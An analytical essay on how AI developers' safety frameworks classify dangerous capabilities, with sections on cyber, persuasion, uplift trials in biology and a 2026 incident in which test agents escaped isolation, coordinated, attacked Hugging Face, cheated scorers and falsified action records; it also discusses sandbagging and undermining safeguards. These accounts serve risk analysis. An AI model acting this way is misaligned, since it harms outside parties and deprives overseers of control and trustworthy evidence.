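The case for calling a capability dangerous in itself is strongest for help with dangerous biological work. The main doubt is how well the tests predict what a novice would achieve in a real laboratory. The label also applies only above a certain level of ability, because a model that only repeats what is in a library book gives people nothing they couldn't already find.

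Vulnerability discovery is harder to classify, because finding a flaw is also the first step in fixing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) did not count vulnerability discovery towards its lower risk levels, on the grounds that harm comes mainly from building an attack and using it. Its higher levels covered models that could both find and exploit vulnerabilities. The 2025 version also links the two, referring to automating "the discovery and exploitation" of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

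Recent models can both find unknown software flaws and develop ways to exploit them. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra could do this in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two months later, OpenAI released a specialised model to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said this model had found 81 serious unknown flaws in Firefox and had helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun releasing fixes.

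These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it has become small. A model that only reports flaws is risk-increasing, because the attacker must still build the exploit, get into the target and avoid detection. A model that can carry out the whole attack when given a goal such as "shut down this hospital" is dangerous in itself.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

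Persuasion was one of OpenAI's four tracked categories in 2023. The company reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast, while a model could produce material of the same quality at almost no cost. At the lowest of OpenAI's four levels, a model was about as persuasive as a poor article. At the second it matched an ordinary newspaper opinion piece, and at the third a "country-wide change agent". At the highest, it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest".

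In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks don't meet the framework's criteria. The framework doesn't specify which criterion persuasion fails, but it refers to the definition of severe harm. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

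Whether to track persuasion probably depends on how severe harm is defined. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues counted disruption of the social and political order as extreme harm, and one of their examples was "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. If a model helped an unpopular party win an election, that might be extreme harm under the 2023 definition but not severe harm under OpenAI's, unless the new government then started a war or wrecked the economy. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kinds of harm matter, and experiments on how persuasive models are can't resolve that part.

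Researchers can settle other parts of the dispute by randomly assigning people to talk to a model or to a skilled human campaigner, then comparing how many change their minds, donate money or sign a petition. If the model clearly did better, that would be strong evidence that persuasion is measurable and, at a model's prices, net new. It would be weaker evidence of severity, because a shift in opinion after one conversation may fade, and rival campaigns can use the same models. OpenAI's upper persuasion levels from 2023 would be harder still to test, since no ethics committee would let researchers try to persuade volunteers to ruin their own lives.

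*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI should at least have kept persuasion on its list for further research. The essay accepts that society has to respond to AI persuasion but denies that this relieves OpenAI of its own duty. That seems right, since OpenAI tracks biological weapons even though they also call for defences outside the company, such as vaccines and the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, although faster research kills nobody directly and the danger comes from what later models might do. OpenAI therefore seems to require a more direct link to harm for persuasion than for self-improvement.

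Google noticed some of the same features but keeps "harmful manipulation" in its framework as an exploratory critical level. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google notes that such harm develops more slowly than other kinds and that social defences may work against it, and it treats these as reasons to avoid very costly security measures.

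OpenAI has since brought manipulation back into its documents in a weaker form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, includes harmful manipulation among its four categories of systemic risk. The framework defines three tiers of severity each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring a released model is a better defence against influence operations than testing it beforehand. A single persuasive message looks innocent, and a campaign becomes visible only across thousands of coordinated accounts, which monitoring can detect. However, monitoring can't help with a model whose weights are public.

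The rules for model behaviour are also a partial substitute. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its rules around five values, including human agency. Under the revised rules, models should help users make their own decisions. But according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company admitted that its models do not yet fully reflect the new rules.

### Dangers that nobody can test yet

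Requiring a danger to be measurable can exclude serious dangers. A developer has no tracked category for a capability it hasn't worked out how to test, which gives it a reason not to work very hard on the test. The requirement also favours dangers that resemble the subjects of existing exams, because testers can write questions about virology more easily than they can simulate the slow corruption of a government.

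Nuclear weapons are a real example of this problem. They meet OpenAI's standard of severity more easily than anything else, yet the 2025 version moved them off the tracked list. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, above all the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. These barriers are a better reason for thinking that a chatbot adds little, because secrecy only explains why OpenAI can't find out how much it adds.

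OpenAI replies that a danger which fails the criteria can still go on its list of Research Categories, which includes nuclear weapons and for which the company develops threat models and tests. Its models are also supposed to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons. Within its tracked areas, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. That is a sensible way to handle an inconclusive test, but it doesn't help where no test exists.

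A stronger defence of the requirement is that a threshold has to be detectable to be useful. If a company promises to hold back a model once it becomes "too manipulative" but cannot tell when that happens, the promise will never take effect. Google deals with this by setting a provisional level and developing the tests alongside it. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it had built new evaluations of manipulation, including studies with human participants. This arrangement seems better, because the danger stays on the list while the tests are being developed, and poor measurement affects how confidently the company can act.

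### Frequent harms below the bar

The bar for severity creates a different problem, because many small harms can cause more deaths on average than a rare disaster. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one capability creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or 100 expected deaths a year. Another helps abusive partners track down people who have fled from them, and leads to 200 separate murders a year. The second leads to twice as many deaths on average, but only the first could lead to thousands of deaths at once.

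OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the deaths to occur in one event. After ten years, the second capability would have led to 2,000 deaths, which is "thousands" on a generous reading. But the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable makes that reading difficult, since the police, the courts and the developer could all have stepped in after the first few cases. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the harm must arise "from a single incident", so the scattered murders would not count.

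OpenAI replies that its other safety measures deal with many harms below the bar, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Meta likewise leaves gradual or partly remediable harms to its other safety processes. It makes sense to treat rare disasters separately, because a company may have no clear evidence of a pandemic risk until a pandemic has begun. Frequent harms produce victims, complaints and statistics, so a company can correct its mistakes as it goes. However, the strength of the reply depends on how well the other processes work, and the frameworks do not promise to hold back a model until they do.

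Meta and Google now cover some lesser harms. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels", one of which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Meta counts large-scale fraud as a catastrophic outcome. In its scenario, AI systems choose victims, invent personalities, win people's trust over long conversations and move the stolen money, all at much lower cost than a human gang. Taking $2,000 from each of five million people would total $10 billion, though no single theft would make the news. The scheme would also depend on persuasion. Meta's framework therefore covers persuasion used to take people's savings, though it doesn't cover persuasion used to change their votes.

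## Capabilities that raise risk only in combination

No single ability in Meta's fraud scenario is enough to steal anything, and a bank could use the same abilities to offer its customers loans. Developers can't sensibly judge such risk-increasing abilities one at a time.

### OpenAI's Research Categories

OpenAI's 2025 framework has five Research Categories, including nuclear weapons. Some of the others "do not cause direct risks themselves", but further progress in them could weaken the safeguards that OpenAI relies on in its tracked areas.

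Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. An agent that can run a firm's accounts for a month has much of the same ability. If a model with long-range autonomy has also reached the High or Critical level in any tracked area, OpenAI requires a report explaining why the model won't cause severe harm on its own initiative. Possible arguments are that the model reliably follows instructions, that overseers would catch a harmful action, or that the model has no access to anything it could damage. The simplest argument, that the model can't do much without a person directing it, doesn't apply to a model with long-range autonomy.

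Sandbagging means performing differently in a test than in real use, usually by underperforming. Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model that solves at least half the tasks in a hacking test. A model that could solve 70% solves only 40%, so the company releases it without them. The danger comes from the model's hacking ability, which sandbagging hid from the company. OpenAI's response is to find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound for the model's real ability. If testers think the model could be hiding up to 30 percentage points, they should treat its 40% as 70%. This is safe, but it also puts unnecessary safeguards on a model that scores 40% without sandbagging.

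OpenAI treats "undermining safeguards" separately. This includes a model deceiving its overseers, colluding with the models that monitor it, or planting flaws in safety code. If a model with High or Critical capabilities behaves this way, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are sufficient despite the behaviour. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards both involve an ability and a propensity to use it, since a model that could fool its testers but never does causes no problem.

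Autonomous replication and adaptation fits this class less well. OpenAI defines it as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, obtain the resources to keep running, and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, all without using a tracked capability. A model that met the whole definition would need very little else to do severe harm, so the full capability is closer to dangerous in itself. The skills that make it up, such as renting a server or earning money online, are ordinary risk-increasing capabilities. OpenAI left autonomous replication and adaptation off its tracked list because the threat model was not yet mature. The planned response is to make it a tracked category.

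### Capabilities, propensities and affordances in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI separates a model's abilities from its tendencies and its surroundings. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is meant only for the most advanced models, and the people who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

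The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might lead to such a risk "alone or in combination with other factors". Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The chapter groups their sources under three headings. The right-hand column of this table shows how these sources could combine in an imaginary hospital.

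| Heading in the Code | Some of the entries | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| "Model capabilities" | "offensive cyber capabilities"; "capabilities to operate autonomously" | The model can find and exploit flaws in the hospital's software |
| "Model propensities" | "misalignment with human intent"; "lawlessness" | When a technician asks it to fix a printer, it breaks into other machines to finish the job |
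| "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources" | "access to tools"; "scalability"; "level of human oversight" | It has a network login, runs as 500 copies, and nobody reads its logs |

An affordance is something the model's setting allows it to do. The third heading also covers conditions outside the model, including the number of users, the balance between attackers and defenders, and the vulnerability of whatever the model might affect. These can all change after release even if the model stays the same. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the Code therefore requires providers to consider more than capabilities.

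The Code also allows for this in the timing of tests. Companies have to choose points at which to run quick evaluations, and they can define these points by user access or affordances as well as by training. A company could therefore retest an old model before connecting it to customers' email. OpenAI reconsiders an existing model after a significant change in how it is deployed. When it gave its model Astra the highest cyber rating, it specified that the finding holds "with the right tools and access".

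However, the Code lists weapons capabilities alongside the ability to process images and audio. It does not rank its sources of risk or indicate how much one adds to the risk from another.

### How small improvements multiply

The numbers in this section are invented. Suppose a harm requires three steps and an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If a model raises the chance for one step to 90%, the overall chance is 0.9%. Raising it for two steps gives 8.1%, and raising it for all three gives 72.9%.

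The three improvements are identical, but the first adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall chance and the last adds 64.8. New models tend to improve at many things at once, so the overall chance could go from 0.1% to 72.9% without anyone seeing the stages in between.

Multiplying the figures in this way assumes the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't make success at another more or less likely. This assumption is often false. Suppose a tenth of attackers are skilled groups with a 91% chance of success at each step, and the rest are amateurs with a 1% chance. The average chance of success at each step is still 10%, but about 7.5% of attempts succeed, 75 times as many as multiplying the averages would give. Nearly all the successes come from the skilled groups.

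In the extreme case, an attempt that succeeds at one step succeeds at all of them, so the overall chance is 10%. Raising the chance at a single step to 90% makes no difference, because nine attempts in ten still fail at the other two. Raising it to 90% at all three steps makes the overall chance 90%. Success at one step can also make success at another less likely, as when an attacker who hurries through one step sets off an alarm at the next. The overall chance could then be lower than 0.1%, or even zero.

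Correlation between steps matters much less when each step is easy. With a 90% chance of success at each of three steps, at most 30% of attempts can fail, so the overall chance of success must be between 70% and 90%. With a 10% chance at each, it could be between zero and 10%. Separate tests of each skill are therefore a poor guide to the total risk from a weak model, but if a model passes all of them easily, correlation between the steps can't lower the risk much.

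### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks. An agent passes a task by breaking into a piece of software and retrieving a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

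The attack worked because the agents had the cyber skill to find and combine previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's research systems and then in Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Less skilled agents with the same aims would probably have tried many times and failed.

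The agents' autonomy let them continue the attack for days without human direction. They divided up the work, asked each other for help and assigned tasks. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

Communication can make a large difference even if no agent becomes more skilled. In a variation on the three-step example, suppose 50 isolated agents each have a 10% chance of solving each step. The chance that at least one of them completes all three is about 5%. If agents can share their solutions, the group needs only one success at each step, and its chance rises to over 98%. This again assumes independence, and copies of one model may well get stuck in the same place. OpenAI notes that it deliberately trains agents to communicate on shared tasks and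 that this is not a problem on its own.

Propensity explains why the agents used their skills against Hugging Face, an outside company that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI identified four patterns of misaligned behaviour: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway, while others saw the same message board and declined. This variation is good evidence that the ability to attack and the tendency to do so are separate, although the agents came from more than one model. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

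The test set-up gave the agents a reason to cheat and left them largely unsupervised. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and some were impossible. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do, and it was not monitoring their written reasoning during these tests. It later found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure in such tests "can drop over 100x" with the software and instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT, so if that figure is right, the setting alone can change the risk a hundredfold.

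Persistence is hard to classify because working on a problem for days is an ability, but refusing to give up on an impossible one is a propensity. The test also gave the agents no safe way to stop. Agents had already worked out the flags, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary cause, while METR thinks the main aim was to understand the scorer. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to hurt Hugging Face.

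The evidence is limited because METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the week of 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The team did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, including the hundredfold figure. Nobody can say what percentage of the incident was caused by skill, autonomy, propensity or the set-up. If all four were necessary, removing any one would have prevented the incident, so dividing the cause into percentages makes no sense.

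OpenAI had warned of this combination in 2025, when it said that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the isolation and monitoring meant to contain it, and so compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. But for models rated High in cybersecurity, its framework required safeguards against misalignment only before large-scale internal deployment. Testing arguably doesn't count as deployment, so the requirement may have come too late to help.

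### Does the class include everything?

Better reasoning and reading help with nearly every step of nearly every attack, so both meet the definition of a risk-increasing capability. The Code's list includes using tools and "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks", which describe almost any useful AI agent. Restricting every capability with this label would prevent companies from releasing any good model, but the label would be pointless if it had no consequences. Shevlane and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving such general skills off their list.

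One reply is that a risk-increasing capability should lead to monitoring and a combined assessment rather than restriction. OpenAI treats long-range autonomy roughly this way. A model that has this ability but scores poorly in every tracked area needs no special report. If its cyber skills reach the High level, OpenAI has to consider its autonomy and cyber skills together. OpenAI also states that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life, including isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse after release.

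The reply answers the objection only if the assessment is specific. With a threat model that lists the steps leading to a harm, testers can measure how far better reasoning has raised the chance of success at each step. A developer can't work out what to check just from the fact that reasoning is classed as risk-increasing. An ability deserves attention if it noticeably changes a step in a credible path to harm, especially when the other steps are already easy. By this standard, long-range autonomy matters a great deal in a skilled hacking model with internet access and very little in a model that can only summarise documents.

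Some evidence suggests that monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what to look for, so the replay was a fairly easy test. A September incident is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

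Monitoring, however, adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Somebody also has to act on the results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how serious these signs were. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

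Restriction is still the right response in some cases. After the incident, OpenAI limited its models' internet access and isolated their test environments more strictly, which reduced the opportunities for harm without making the models less capable. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. A pause holds back capability, but it is reasonable when a company has just learned that its safeguards don't work and hasn't yet replaced them.

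Monitoring and combined assessment also depend on honest evidence. METR found that agents in the July incident had researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. A model that sandbags also corrupts its test results. A developer can reasonably leave long-range planning in a model and monitor its use, but has a much stronger reason to train out any tendency to sandbag or tamper with records, because ordinary users gain nothing from either and both make the model's other abilities harder to assess.

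## Measuring uplift: the evidence from biology

Whether pathogen guidance is dangerous in itself or only risk-increasing depends on how much it helps the people who have it. Nobody can tell that by reading the guidance, so researchers compare people who attempt a task with a model to people who attempt it without one. The difference in their performance is the model's uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations of how far models help people with harmful tasks, and eight of them concern biological, chemical or similar weapons.

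### How an uplift study works

Participants in an uplift study should resemble the attacker in the threat model, since results from PhD biologists don't reliably predict results for novices. The task has to be a safe substitute for the real one, such as writing a plan that experts grade or doing laboratory work with a harmless virus. The comparison group needs realistic tools, normally the internet, because otherwise the study would credit the model with facts anyone could find with a search engine. Researchers also have to choose an outcome to measure, such as a grade, the time taken, or whether a laboratory product passes a test.

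Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone as well. Suppose people score 40 out of 100 without the model and 80 with it. If the model alone also scores 80, they may have just copied its answers, and someone who knew less could probably do the same. If the model alone scores 50, the people using it contributed to the higher score, and less capable people might gain less.

Uplift can be measured as the difference between two groups' success rates (absolute uplift) or as the ratio between them (relative uplift). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 68.8% of novices with access to language models succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of those who had only the internet. The absolute uplift was about 14 percentage points, and the relative uplift was about 1.25.

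Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units and works with any kind of score. However, it can mislead when the baseline is very high or very low. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern, but with a baseline of 55.3%, the ratio could not exceed 1.8 even if everyone with a model succeeded. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability and needs the closest scrutiny. But in a study with ten people per group, one success in the model group and none in the other would make the ratio infinite, and that could easily be luck. A study should therefore report both kinds of uplift and how uncertain they are.

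Exam questions are much cheaper than experiments with people, and models do very well on them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, experts average 22.1%. Anthropic reports a score of 56% for its model Mythos 5 in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. But an expert wrote each question, so the model always gets a clear problem description in the right technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to recognise unhealthy cells by eye, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words.

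### Studies of written plans

The early uplift studies tested planning and research, not laboratory work. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a red-team study in which fifteen teams played attackers planning biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the plans of the teams with a model scored 6% lower for viability than those of the other teams. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily have been due to chance.

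OpenAI tested 100 people the same year on research tasks related to creating a biological threat. Half were biologists with PhDs and half were students, and half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The measures included accuracy, completeness and time taken. Vaccaro and colleagues give an overall ratio of 1.15, again not significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones. They were also small, with 25 people per condition in OpenAI's study and four to six teams per condition in the other, so they could have missed a real effect.

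Anthropic's 2025 planning trial had a different result. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In figures collected by Vaccaro and colleagues, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group, a significant difference. The group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.5 times as high, which was not significant, although Anthropic's earlier report on that model had given a significant ratio of 2.1 for the same kind of task. A change this large suggests that studies of this size are unreliable.

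A ratio of 2.5 compares the plans' scores, so it doesn't mean that the plans were 2.5 times as likely to work. A plan can earn marks for nine steps out of ten and still fail because of the tenth. The ratio also depends on where the grading scale starts. If two plans score 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, the ratio is 2, but on a scale from 0 to 9 the same plans would score 1 and 3, and the ratio would be 3.

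Success at a harmless task may also not predict success at the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar tasks are and checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on another. This would be a real improvement, but in their worked-out procedure they accept a correlation of only 0.25. That leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained, which is too much if a company is relying on the harmless task to decide whether to release a model. Nobody can ethically carry out the most important check, which is a comparison with the dangerous task itself.

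### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

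Together, the five tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions. They received no instruction apart from safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. For each task, they received a goal and had to work out the method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

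The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models succeeded at all three, as did five people without them. The table also gives results for growing cells and estimates from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted to all the tasks together.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
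|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | not given here |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | not given here |
| Core tasks, statistical estimate | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, statistical estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The models seem to have helped people make progress even when they did not finish the tasks. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the last four tasks, and the group with models did better at 21 of them. They also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. Assembling DNA was harder because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.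 Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because videos can show how to handle equipment.

### Why the trial neither shows uplift nor rules it out

Only nine people completed the core tasks. One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have given that group the higher rate. The interval for the ratio is therefore wide, and its range of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

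Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because the real rates were so low, the trial had little statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, rising to 73% if they had tripled the odds.

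The statistical estimate of 1.42 uses more of the data because it combines all five tasks. It implies an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task, which is suggestive but well short of the usual standard of proof. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished. The same statistical model gives 1.32 for the core tasks together, taking differences in skill into account. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for three tasks would give 2.9, but this ignores the fact that the same people tend to do well or badly at several tasks.

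A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. To test whether an effect is small enough to ignore, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect they could safely ignore, then check whether the data exclude anything larger. The estimate for a typical task, whose interval ends at 2.62, would pass if we could ignore any ratio below 5, but fail if we could ignore only ratios below 1.5. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but those models could have made no difference or doubled a novice's chances.

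A larger trial could narrow this down, but it would be expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. By a standard approximation, detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% with that reliability would take more than 500 people in each group, each with eight weeks of laboratory access.

For the classification, the absolute success rate is more informative than the ratio. With a model, a free laboratory and all the materials, 73 of the 77 participants still failed to complete the core tasks. Access to a mid-2025 model was not enough for people like them to succeed within eight weeks, so the capability was not dangerous in itself. A real attacker would face more obstacles, because the trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But a real attacker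 could also take more than eight weeks, study at home and ask a friend for help.

### Anthropic's two levels

Later models are much more capable, and most of the public evidence about them comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic uses two levels of chemical and biological (CB) capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

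CB-1 and CB-2 both depend on uplift, but for very different people. A model that supplies basic laboratory knowledge could be at CB-1 and still be useless to a state weapons programme, which has plenty of trained staff. At CB-2, the team already has money and scientists, and the model supplies the one scarce skill they still lack.

In June 2026 Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model, while admitting that it was hard to be fully confident. The company concluded that the model was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances. In July, Anthropic also treated Opus 5, which was newer but no more capable, as CB-1 and not CB-2.

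The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise about protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence with Mythos 5. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic infers that the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage would have been without it. There were also only six teams, and if all were equally good, two generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five by chance.

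Anthropic also ran two exercises on weapons. In the chemical one, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet, and the company reports significant uplift. In the biological one, five teams rated their own uplift as moderate to high at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 because of two weaknesses. The model rarely came up with ideas that the reviewers thought were really new, and it tended to go along with a user's plan even after pointing out flaws in it. The company could not test any of the biological designs in practice, so its conclusion is about how good they looked to experts.

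The finding on Mythos 5 may also depend partly on the threshold's new wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by a service that tracks companies' policies, CB-2 previously focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now requires a model to replace world-leading expertise, a change Anthropic calls a clarification. A model that materially improves an expert team's chances might well have met the older description.

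*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version posted on LessWrong, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2. But it objects that the evidence depends heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. It also criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although the company had let outsiders examine the model for other dangers. Both criticisms seem fair. A few experts can notice an obvious danger, but when a model is close to the threshold, the result may depend on which experts the company asked.

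### Suspicious use in practice

Uplift studies measure what people could do with a model, while a company's records may show what they try to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate.

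The cases differ in how much the models helped. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for work on making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The application came through a platform that served dozens of researchers, and the platform's developer later routed such requests to other companies' models. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the filters restricted the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help limited and mostly clerical. For a third user, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour.

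The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, which researchers study partly to develop painkillers. Anthropic's filters mostly let this work through, because the company had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that filters can't separate good from bad purposes in such technical work and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users.

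None of the five cases measures uplift, since nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude. Writing a grant application in an hour is evidence that Claude saved time, but the scientist might have written an equally good one in a month without it. The cases are also a selection. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases do establish that some virologists who may have access to dangerous viruses want these models enough to evade Anthropic's controls. Such people already have most of what they would need to cause harm, so trials with undergraduates reveal very little about them.

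### Rare experts, many attempts and outdated tests

Averages can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of potential attackers are skilled, and that a model raises their chance of success from 10% to 60% but leaves everyone else's at 0.1%. A trial with 50 typical people in each group would have about one skilled person per group. The expected number of successes would be about 0.15 without the model and 0.65 with it, so both groups could easily have none. Yet the model would have made the most dangerous people six times as likely to succeed. Researchers could test skilled people separately, but there are few of them, and some of the most relevant experts work for governments.

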